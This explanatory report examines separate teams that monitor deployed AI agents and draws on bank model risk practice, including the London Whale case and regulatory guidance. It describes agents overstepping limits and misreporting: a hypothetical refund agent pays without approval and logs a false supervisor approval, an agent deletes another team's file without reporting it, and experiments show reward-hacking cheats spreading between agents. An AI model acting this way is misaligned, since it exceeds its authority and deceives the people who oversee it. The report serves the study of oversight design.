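# Separate teams inside organisations for monitoring deployed AI agents

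## What a separate monitoring team is and why organisations create one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as databases, email or a command line. It chooses each step based on the result of the last, often without a person's approval. Companies run agents for their customers and their own staff, and someone has to monitor what the agents do after release. Often the team that built the agent does this. Other organisations assign the monitoring to a separate team, because they expect people who gain nothing from an agent's success to notice more of its failures and report them sooner.

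Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that her blender arrived cracked, the agent finds the order, checks the shop's policy, returns the money through the payment system and sends a reply. Its instructions let it refund up to £100 on its own, but for larger amounts it must get a supervisor's approval first. A team of five people, the builder team, designed the agent, wrote those instructions, connected the tools and released it. Their manager judges them on how well it works.

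Every run of an agent leaves a trace, which records the instructions, the model's reasoning where that is visible, each tool call, the results and the final output. How much of this a company keeps depends partly on cost. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive to be practical, and that the records are scattered among companies that do not share them.

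The monitoring function is the people and tools that an organisation assigns to watch agents after release, whoever those people report to. If the shop has its builders read the traces, they are the monitoring function. It matters that people are assigned to the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity carried out by designated, trained people, and says it does not arise just because somebody happens to be looking.

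The shop's agent handles perhaps 3,000 requests a day, and five people cannot read that many traces, so an AI monitor does most of the reading. This is a model that reads another model's traces and flags those that need attention. A person reviews the flagged cases and escalates the serious ones to someone with the authority to act. The monitoring function's coverage is the share of all agent activity it can see, and coverage costs money too. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of one kind of automatic filter from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky.

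### Testing, monitoring and audit

Before release, the builders presumably tried the agent on a few hundred old refund requests. Such testing shows whether the agent can handle the cases somebody thought of, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives two reasons why that is not enough. First, companies want agents that work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take. Second, thoroughly testing behaviour over many steps costs so much more than testing single answers that most companies cannot afford reliable coverage. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add that risk can build up over a long exchange even when each step looks harmless, so they want reviewers to judge whole runs.

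A periodic audit covers past activity. For example, an auditor might sample fifty of the year's refunds every December and check whether the shop followed its own rules, including its rules about monitoring. The auditor may well discover then that the agent went wrong in March.

Monitoring covers the time in between, and Gaube and colleagues describe two forms it can take. In real-time oversight, a person stops or corrects a single action before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people study how the system behaves over many tasks and then retrain or redesign it. At the shop, someone doing real-time oversight would hold back one suspicious payment, while someone doing systemic oversight would find that the agent had grown steadily more generous since a model update in the spring.

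### A run that looks perfect and is not

Monitoring can cover an agent's performance, its safety, or both. Performance monitoring tracks task success, cost, delay and complaints, while safety monitoring looks for unauthorised actions, data leaks, deception and harm to customers. A team can be good at one and do very little of the other.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent for a £180 refund on a broken coffee machine. The agent finds the order, confirms the fault from a photograph and asks a supervisor to approve the refund. The supervisor doesn't reply, but the agent pays the refund anyway and closes the case with the note "approved by supervisor". The run takes four minutes and costs eleven pence, and the customer leaves a five-star review.

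On the builders' dashboard, this is one of the best runs of the day. A safety reviewer who reads the same trace finds a payment the agent had no authority to make and a false statement in the shop's records. Nobody complains, partly because the customer may well have deserved the money, so the case will never appear in a count of complaints.

Agents have done similar things in practice. The public catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and tried to hide what it had done or avoid detection.

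### The three lines and effective challenge

Large companies, especially banks, have an older model for oversight called the "three lines", in which the business owns its risks, a separate risk function challenges the business, and internal audit checks both. At the shop, the refund agent's builders and the customer service department would own the risk that the agent pays out wrongly. A risk function with its own head would read the agent's traces and question the builders' decisions. Internal auditors, who answer to the board, would check that the builders had followed the rules and that the risk function had actually challenged them.

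A separate monitoring team fits most naturally in the risk function, but a company can also place it alongside the developers who build the agents, under the same director, and still call it separate.

The risk function should give the business effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get changes made. The phrase comes from American guidance to banks on their models. A reviewer who spots the false approval note, emails the builders, gets a friendly answer and sees the same thing again the next week has reviewed the agent critically but has not provided effective challenge, because nothing changed.

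AI developers have only partly committed to such arrangements in their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these policies and finds that most of the companies lack a mechanism for independent oversight, which separates the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so that commercial pressure does not override safety. On commitment to independent internal audit, Microsoft scored highest with 50%, while Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% each. These scores cover only written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

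### Five parts of independence

A monitoring team can be independent of the builders in one respect and entirely dependent on them in another, so it helps to consider each kind of independence separately.

| Part | The monitoring team has it if | How the shop could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | its head answers to someone other than the builders' manager | The monitors report to the director who promised the board that the agent would save £2 million |
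| Incentives | its pay and promotion do not depend on the agent's success | The monitors share a bonus that grows with every refund the agent handles alone |
| Access to evidence | it can read full traces without asking the builders | The builders send over a weekly sample that they picked themselves |
| Technical independence | its tools do not rely on the builders' code or on the agent's own model | The AI monitor runs on the same model as the agent, with instructions that the builders wrote |
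| Authority to stop | it can pause or withdraw the agent without the builders' consent | The monitors may file a ticket |

Outsiders tend to hear only about a monitoring team's reporting line, because that is the only part of the arrangement an organisation chart shows. Access to evidence is probably the easiest part to lose without anyone noticing, since honest and competent reviewers who work from a hand-picked sample will keep truthfully reporting that they found nothing.

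The authority to stop an AI system has drawn the most attention. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. Kasneci and Kasneci make a similar complaint about reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority. A poll of technology executives by the consultancy EY, *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), gives a rough idea of how often that power is missing. According to a summary on the wiki State of AI, half of AI governance leaders had full independent authority to halt a project, and 42% of projects could be halted only by the board or the chief executive.

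### Why organisations separate the watching from the building

The simplest reason for a separate team is that builders want good results. This argument has three premises: the builders' standing depends on the agent's success, deciding whether a run counts as a failure takes judgement, and people's judgement tends to drift towards their own interests. This can happen without anyone lying. A builder reviewing the £180 refund sees that the customer was satisfied, assumes the supervisor was probably away, and files the missing approval under minor issues. After forty such decisions, the shop's payment limit no longer has any effect.

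The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, is one source of evidence that agents finish tasks in ways their owners would not accept. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published the results for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. The run was a success measured by free disk space, but the agent had deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

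Cheating rates differed greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The error ranges are wide. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

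If the lowest of these rates held at the refund desk, about 24 of its 3,000 daily runs would involve cheating. The true rate could be far lower, because handling refunds is not a test scenario. The tracker is good evidence that an agent can complete its task and do damage along the way. But the argument from the builders' stake depends on whether builders overlook such runs, which Gray Swan did not test.

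Another argument for a separate team is that, as an organisation adds agents, failures may spread between them without any builder team seeing it. The shop might add a complaints agent, a stock agent and a delivery agent, each built by a different team, that all read and write the same case notes. Each builder team sees only its own agent's traces, so none can see a bad habit pass from one agent to another through the notes. This is a reason for a separate team only if agents from different teams read one another's work and failures can spread that way.

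In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish as specified. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

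The same thing happened on a larger scale and without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked much better before the record showed a cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

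If other agents have read a bad run before it is found, someone also has to identify those agents and contact their builders quickly. A team that sees only one agent's traces cannot do this. The experiments also suggest that an agent's record when it works alone is a poor guide to how it will behave among others, since the 7% and 94% figures are for the same model.

These findings carry over only partly to a refund desk. Every task was a programming problem, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Earlier exposure made little difference when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, which are roughly what the shop's agents would share. In that setup, 39% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% without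 the exposure. The argument from the fleet is therefore strong where agents see one another's accepted work in full, as coding agents often do, and weaker elsewhere.

The second reason for a separate team does not depend on contagion. Somebody has to know which agents exist, because a builder team cannot monitor an agent it has not heard of. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity, and EY found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. Both figures deserve some suspicion, since a software vendor commissioned the Osterman survey and EY is a consultancy.

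Reading traces also takes specialised skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and their visible reasoning often did not mention it, so a reviewer has to reconstruct what happened from the model's actions. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout. An organisation would struggle to put people skilled at reading traces in every builder team, so it makes sense to pool them.

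But Srikumar and Nguyen also stress that triage skill is not enough. Judging whether an agent's decision to turn down a client was defensible or discriminatory takes someone who knows the field, and such people tend to work in the business. The need for triage skill is a reason to have a central pool of reviewers, but only a weak reason to keep them separate from the business.

Monitoring doesn't help if nobody can switch the agent off. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that in March 2026 exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Some harms grow by the minute, and builders have a reason to wait for more evidence because a pause counts as a failure for them. So the power to stop an agent should lie with someone who isn't penalised for using it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work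 on agents that take irreversible actions. The shop, for example, cannot unsend an email. This makes it more valuable to stop agents early, and an office that can stop them but can't see their traces live will mostly act too late.

### What distance from the builders costs

The people who build an agent know things about it that its traces don't record. For example, a shop's payment system might return an odd "pending" message on Friday nights, while the bank processes its weekly batch. A builder would recognise it at once, but an outside reviewer might flag two hundred traces and call someone on Monday. When the fault is real, the delay is worse, because the reviewer must first understand the problem and then persuade the people who can fix it, who might have found it themselves within an hour. This is the main objection to separate monitoring, and it is why many software companies keep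 builders on call for their own systems. *Regulating AI Agents* also notes that even effective oversight can undermine agents' ability to operate autonomously, which is what makes them worth having. Builders may also monitor their agent less closely if they know another team is doing it.

Some critics would rather limit what agents can do than rely on monitoring them. The shop should set the payment system to refuse any refund above £100 without a supervisor's code. That would have blocked the £180 payment, but it would not have prevented the agent from writing a false note. Srikumar and Nguyen reply to the critics, roughly, that limits work for the failures someone predicted and that monitoring is for the others.

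The objection that a separate team lacks the builders' knowledge is strongest for performance faults and first response, where speed matters and the builders have an interest in fixing the problem because they want the agent working again. It is weaker for deciding how serious a safety failure is, or whether the agent should keep running, because the builders' interest may favour the wrong decision. A company can have the builders receive the alerts and make the repairs, while the separate team reads the same traces, decides what counts as serious and has the power to stop the agent. Having two teams read the same traces costs more than having one, and would be hard to justify for an agent that summarises meeting notes.

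### How many organisations have such a team

Nobody seems to know how many organisations have a separate monitoring team. The available surveys count policies, committees and accountable managers, and a company can have all of these without anyone who reads its agents' traces.

The nearest thing to an official figure comes from a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It found that 75% of the firms already used AI. A law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), reports that 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, and that most named three or more accountable persons or bodies. The survey was conducted before most firms had agents. In the United States, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness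 in Finance* (2026) examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest money managers. Of these, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those 75 also disclosed a formal policy for governing it. The research survey *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers agents, but it surveyed 306 practitioners who build them, so it gives the builders' view and does not count separate monitors.

Commercial surveys differ widely on how many organisations have a dedicated AI governance team. ITPro's *AI is “forcing a fundamental shift” in data privacy and governance* reports that three-quarters of organisations have a dedicated AI governance body, but only 12% call theirs mature. Optro, a vendor, reports that a dedicated team is responsible for AI governance in only 10% of organisations. Both can be true if most of the dedicated bodies are committees without that responsibility. IAPP (2023), the privacy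 professionals' association, found that 60% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year, so its figure includes teams that did not yet exist.

Dedicated AI governance roles seem to be becoming more common, but it is less clear how common they are. IAPP's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation* reports survey results from Stanford's AI Index showing that AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in a year and that companies moved the responsibility from their data and analytics departments to dedicated staff. AI developers publish little that would show whether they have separate teams monitoring their own agents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviewed their safety frameworks and found that they often mention logging and automatic misuse detection, but warns that public documents do not reflect everything a company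 does internally.

Even a good count of these teams would not show whether they achieve anything. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) says that existing research lacks quantitative evidence on whether internal monitoring is associated with better compliance.

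## Independent model risk teams in banks

Large banks had model risk teams long before they had AI agents. These teams sit within the risk function and check models that other people build and use. In banking, a model is a program that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount a portfolio could lose in a day. Large banks have these teams because they rely on many models, and a faulty one can cost the bank money for months before anyone notices, since its output still looks reasonable.

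### What a model risk team does

The team keeps an inventory of the models the bank uses or is developing. In their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve and two other regulators advise banks to consider the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, since several models may rely on the same data or assumption and go wrong together.

The team validates a model before it goes into use. For a model that estimates the chance that a car loan applicant will default, a validator asks why the developers chose these inputs, whether their data came from borrowers like the ones the model will score, and whether a simpler model would do as well. The validator can then approve the model, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a cap on loan size. If the business urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the regulators suggest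 limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

Once the model is in use, ongoing monitoring checks whether conditions have changed. For example, the bank might start selling its loans through car dealers and attract customers who are deeper in debt than those in the developers' data. The model would still score these customers, with no indication that its scores might be less reliable for them.

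The team also compares the model's estimates with what happened, which bankers call outcomes analysis. If the bank lends to 10,000 people and the model puts their average chance of default at 2%, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 30. So if 310 borrowers default, either the model is wrong or something, such as a recession, has hit many borrowers at once, and the validators have to find out which.

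Outcomes analysis is harder for agents than for loan models, because an agent's run often has no single right answer, whereas a loan either defaults or doesn't. In its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, says reviewers have to ask both whether an agent achieved its objective and whether the steps it took were appropriate. A validator who looked only at outcomes would, for example, pass the shop's unauthorised £180 refund.

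### How the American guidance changed

American regulators set out these duties in 2011 in guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. They wanted validators who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They reasoned that people have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they are further from its development and when their pay rewards criticism. In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is shorter and much less specific. The table below draws on a comparison of the two in the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

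| Topic | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Reviewers need enough independence to stay objective |
| Pay | Banks could tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews and how critical they are | Conflicting incentives are a risk, but there is no specific remedy |
| Frequency | A review of each model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
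| Board | The board or its delegates approve the policies and review them every year | Roles and responsibilities should be clear |
| Legal force | Formally non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | Explicitly not enforceable |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not considered | Out of scope |

Under the regulators' 2026 text, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". This is a smaller change from the 2011 text than it looks. In 2011 the regulators already treated independence as a means to an end, which banks should judge by what validators do and achieve. The 2026 text still lists independence, along with expertise and standing, as a condition of effective challenge. Even so, a bank that wanted to save money could take the new wording as permission to let developers validate their own work.

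The loss of legal force may matter more in practice. Under SR 11-7, a head of model risk who wanted more validators could tell the chief executive that examiners would expect them. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from the guidance in SR 26-2. Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely, but the damage may have happened by then. The new guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

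The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that decides on car loans, but not an AI agent that makes the same decisions. For the agent, the bank must rely on its general risk management, which still applies to agents, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The regulators do not seem to have published that request by early December 2026.

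### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The London desk of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades, which were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. In 2013 JPMorgan's management published a detailed investigation, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

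SR 11-7 was already in force when JPMorgan's separate validation team, the Model Review Group, examined a new risk model for the investment office. The team found serious problems with the model but approved it anyway.

The model calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. JPMorgan set the figure so that losses should exceed it on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the investment office's growing positions helped push the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior management, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved an increase to $140 million until the end of the month. The traders believed that the existing model overstated their risk, and a new one was nearly ready.

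A mathematician in the investment office built the value-at-risk model. He had never developed one before, and he had asked for more support than he received. He reported to the front office, which makes the trades, so the people whose risk the model measured were also his managers.

The reviewers objected that staff calculated the figures by hand in a series of spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone" and hard to scale up. They required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with the gains and losses that followed. The investment office had said it lacked the historical data on its positions for more thorough testing.

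A short back-test is weak evidence. If a 95% value-at-risk model works, losses should exceed its figure on about 13 of the 264 trading days in a year. If it reports half the true risk and daily results follow a bell curve, losses should exceed its figure on about 54. That difference is easy to see over a year, but over 20 days the expected numbers are one and four, so a bad model could easily pass by luck.

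The reviewers approved the model at the end of January, on the condition that the investment office automate the calculations. According to the task force, the breached limits had created pressure to finish quickly. The trader who managed the mathematician had urged him in emails to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried as a result and might have become more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The reviewers had no good reason to think that the office could automate the process in time. The office never automated it, and nobody checked whether it had.

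The Senate investigators found that the office's reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million in one day, although its positions had not become any safer. The breach disappeared, and the traders kept buying. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. In April the bank reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

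To measure how much a rate had moved, the mathematician meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but one of the spreadsheets divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved every movement. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, came out as about 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of about 9.5% (10 divided by 105). The task force concluded that the error had probably lowered the reported risk, but could not tell by how much.

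The Model Review Group was formally independent, since it did not report to the investment office. But it had no independent access to evidence and relied on whatever test data the office could supply. It also lacked the standing to get its objections acted on. The reviewers could have refused approval, but they accepted a promise instead, and nobody enforced it.

The worst gap came after approval, when the mathematician went on operating the model himself, changing formulas often, with little control over the data that staff typed in. The investment office had its own risk managers, but the task force found that they saw themselves as users of the model and did not feel responsible for how it worked. A separate team had assessed the model before release, but its builder ran it afterwards under the traders' management. A company would repeat this arrangement if it had a separate team test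 an agent before launch and then left the builders to read its traces.

A stricter review might not have prevented the losses. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, so many other controls were giving warnings, but managers raised the limits or let the breaches stand. The bank had also told the OCC that the new model would sharply reduce the reported risk, and the OCC asked no questions at the time. The case is good evidence that a separate team can fail when it has little standing and no role after release, but much weaker evidence that a better team would have prevented the $6.2 billion loss.

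The Financial Stability Board describes a better outcome at a large international bank, which developed a machine learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing one. The new model did not consistently do so in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The Board does not say who ran the tests, so either the developers or a separate team may have found the problems.

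### Lloyds puts its model risk office in charge

Lloyds Banking Group in Britain has made its model risk office, which already checks the bank's models, ultimately responsible for the introduction of AI systems, Risk.net reports in *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*. "We have true accountability with our second line," said Suzanne Brink, the group's head of responsible AI.

In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asked banks that calculate their capital with their own models to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk. A bank with such a manager, an inventory of its models and a staff of validators already has much of what it needs to oversee agents. Setting up a new department would take far longer, and the department would have to earn the respect of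 the business from scratch.

Risk.net gives two descriptions of the role that Lloyds assigned to its model risk office. In one, the office is accountable for managing the risks of AI, which is a second line's usual job applied to a new kind of system. In the other, it is accountable for the roll-out itself. That would depart from the three lines model, in which the business owns its risks. It would also give the office's managers a stake in the roll-out going well, and they may find it harder to tell the board that an agent should stop.

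It is also unclear what the office can do if it disagrees with the business. Risk.net, which published *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*, also surveyed banks' enterprise risk teams and found that formal veto rights were concentrated among the largest lenders, and that the teams used them only as a last resort.

### What international regulators recommend for agents

The Financial Stability Board's draft, published in June 2026, lists twelve practices that banks, insurers and other financial firms may choose to adopt. According to the draft, it is essential that audit, evaluation, risk management and testing stay separate from the development teams, and that the people doing this work have the skills and power to challenge the developers. The draft also says firms should assign monitoring after release to staff who had no part in designing or developing the system, so that those staff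 stay objective.

That would rule out what JPMorgan did in 2012, when the model's creator kept running it. But the advice on monitoring concerns what staff have worked on, so a firm could follow it even if the monitors report to the builders' manager. A customer service manager who had no part in building the refund agent would qualify, even if her bonus depended on how many refunds it handled. The Board recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, which would help with the bonus problem. This resembles the 2011 American idea about validators' pay, which regulators there had dropped two months earlier.

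The draft also describes how some banks have adapted their model inventories for agents. For an ordinary model, the inventory might record its purpose, its risk rating and who is responsible for it. For an agent, these banks also record an identifier, its components, the tools it can use and the safeguards around it. Some banks reuse one agent for several jobs, so they record the risks of the agent as well as those of each job. A few also certify agents for use within set boundaries. A monitoring team needs this information to tell when an agent has exceeded its permissions.

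The Board suggests recording an agent's important intermediate steps, including its reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and how it judged its own success. Monitors should watch for an agent that queries databases it does not need or opens more customer records than the task requires. The Board also prefers firms to define acceptable performance before they see any results, though it admits that this may be harder to do for agents. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for builders to reclassify failures as minor issues one at a time.

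The Board accepts that AI will do some of this work. One of its forms of oversight is "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI systems watch performance and raise alerts while people stay in control. It expects firms to need this as they run more AI systems, and says that monitoring agents may have to be continuous or performed by AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes this advice to the limits of human review at scale. Firms and individuals remain accountable even when AI does most of the monitoring. An AI monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent, so somebody has to check the monitor.

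Human reviewers can also fail without anyone noticing, so the Board recommends studying their decisions. A reviewer who approves everything an agent proposes may be rubber-stamping, while frequent overruling may mean the agent is unsuited to the job. A bank could do this with little extra work, since it already records approvals. For example, a reviewer who approved 400 payments in an afternoon, each within six seconds, probably did not read them.

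The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report still has twelve voluntary practices, but the Board added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The report also includes a case from a large life insurance company. In testing before release, the company found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

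Singapore has gone further than the United States in covering agents. In December 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a review of how banks there managed AI models. It found that banks generally had independent validators check the riskier systems before release and allowed peer review for the others. The authority's *Consultation Paper on Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly covered generative AI and agents. The proposal called for an accurate inventory, an assessment of how much each use of AI could matter, and controls from development through to monitoring. The authority issued the final guidelines in October 2026.

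Singapore's regulator also worked out some of the practical detail with the industry through Project MindForge, a group of banks, technology companies and consultants that it convened in 2023. The group produced a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026, according to the Financial Stability Board. The American regulators had excluded agents because the technology was changing quickly, while Singapore's included them and left banks to adjust the controls to the risk. A model risk team can at least cite the Singapore approach when a business manager asks why an agent needs a validator.

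### What the banks replied

The industry broadly welcomed the Financial Stability Board's draft but wanted to limit the separate monitoring it would involve. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, asked the Board to make clear that firms can use their existing risk management and need not build parallel structures for AI. It also argued that the business should be able to do its own testing and monitoring for lower-risk uses, without involving the second line.

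Banks have good reason not to send every small tool to the model risk team. The validators would spend their time on trivial cases, and an agent that moves customers' money would wait in the same queue. GFMA also argued that automated checks can work better on low-risk uses than manual reviews that add nothing.

It is hard to decide which uses are low-risk. In the Board's draft, the business itself may assess how important and risky a use of AI is, and GFMA wants firms to develop their own methods for this. A business that wants to launch its agent quickly therefore has a reason to call it low-risk, in which case the second line may never look at it. An agent's risk can also change after the assessment. For example, if a bank approves an agent to draft replies to complaints and three months later somebody lets it pay compensation as well, it still has its old rating even though it is in practice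 a different agent.

GFMA recognised part of this problem in the same letter, writing that approval before release is not enough for systems whose effective capabilities may change afterwards. It asked the Board to cover continuous monitoring during use. The two requests are compatible only if the separate team can see enough of the low-risk agents to notice when one stops being low-risk. One way to do this with little extra work would be for the business to do the monitoring while the model risk team controls the ratings, checks a random sample, and reassesses any agent that gets a new tool.

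GFMA also pointed out that some ordinary model checks do not transfer to agents. Most banks get their language models from a few outside companies, which do not disclose the training data or how they tested the models. A validator who doesn't know what the data were can't check whether they came from the right borrowers. Banks then have to rely on other checks, and the obvious one seems to be watching what the agent does in use. Banks therefore have reason to spend more on monitoring after release, since validators can check less beforehand.

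JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the bank's own reply, sent fourteen years after its London Whale losses, lists eight practices for governing agents. The bank wants to be able to trace each action to a particular agent and to whoever authorised it. It would check during a run whether an action is within the agent's authority, and hold back riskier actions or refer them to a person. It also recommends "circuit breakers" that can pause an agent or revoke its access, and a named person accountable for each agent.

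Some of these would have helped in 2012. For instance, a record of who changed which formula might have exposed the spreadsheet error sooner. The bank also wants reviewers to examine the whole workflow, not just the underlying model, before release and during use. It repeats the Board's advice to look for rubber-stamping.

JPMorgan Chase's eight practices don't include a separate monitoring team. The bank distinguishes accountability (owning the agent and its results) from oversight (watching, challenging and intervening). It asks for a named person to be accountable but doesn't specify who should provide oversight. It may well intend its existing risk function to do so, since it prefers to extend the governance it already has. But another bank could adopt all eight practices and still have the builders review their own agents' traces.

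GFMA and JPMorgan Chase objected to the Board's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". They preferred to focus on whether a firm can trace and control an agent's actions. The comparison with employees could mislead a monitoring team. A manager who asks an employee about a strange payment usually learns something from the answer, but an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong, so a reviewer needs the trace.

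### Whether banks can switch AI off

There is little good evidence on how many banks are prepared to stop a dangerous agent. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, surveyed 230 employees of American banks of all sizes for its US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index for the first half of 2026. The survey's findings do not support American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

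Wolters Kluwer asked the bankers in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Thirty-four percent chose procedures for switching off a model and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, which together make up the 72%. The survey shows that many bankers consider switching off a model one of their bank's weakest areas, but it doesn't show how many banks could stop an agent. A banker who chose switch-off procedures might work at a bank that has an off switch but has never practised using it, and one who chose reporting might work at a bank with no off switch.

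The bankers most often picked lending and underwriting (33%) or debt collection (30%) as the area where automation without enough human control was riskiest. In both areas an agent can harm customers who may not know that anything went wrong.

Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators behind SR 26-2, told American Banker that an agent might take a bad action and then a thousand more within 20 seconds. He compared this to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after accidentally reactivating an old program. A model risk team that meets weekly would be too slow to help in such a case, as would a person who needs an hour to find the right manager. The bank needs automatic limits that halt the agent before anyone investigates.

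Meghji was more worried about a slower failure, in which a model makes thousands of slightly wrong or discriminatory decisions a day for months because nobody set up a way to detect them. An off switch doesn't help in that case, because nobody knows to use it. Model risk teams are used to looking for this kind of failure. A reviewer who compares this month's loan refusals with last year's could notice that an agent has begun turning down more applicants from one part of a city, even though each refusal looks defensible by itself.

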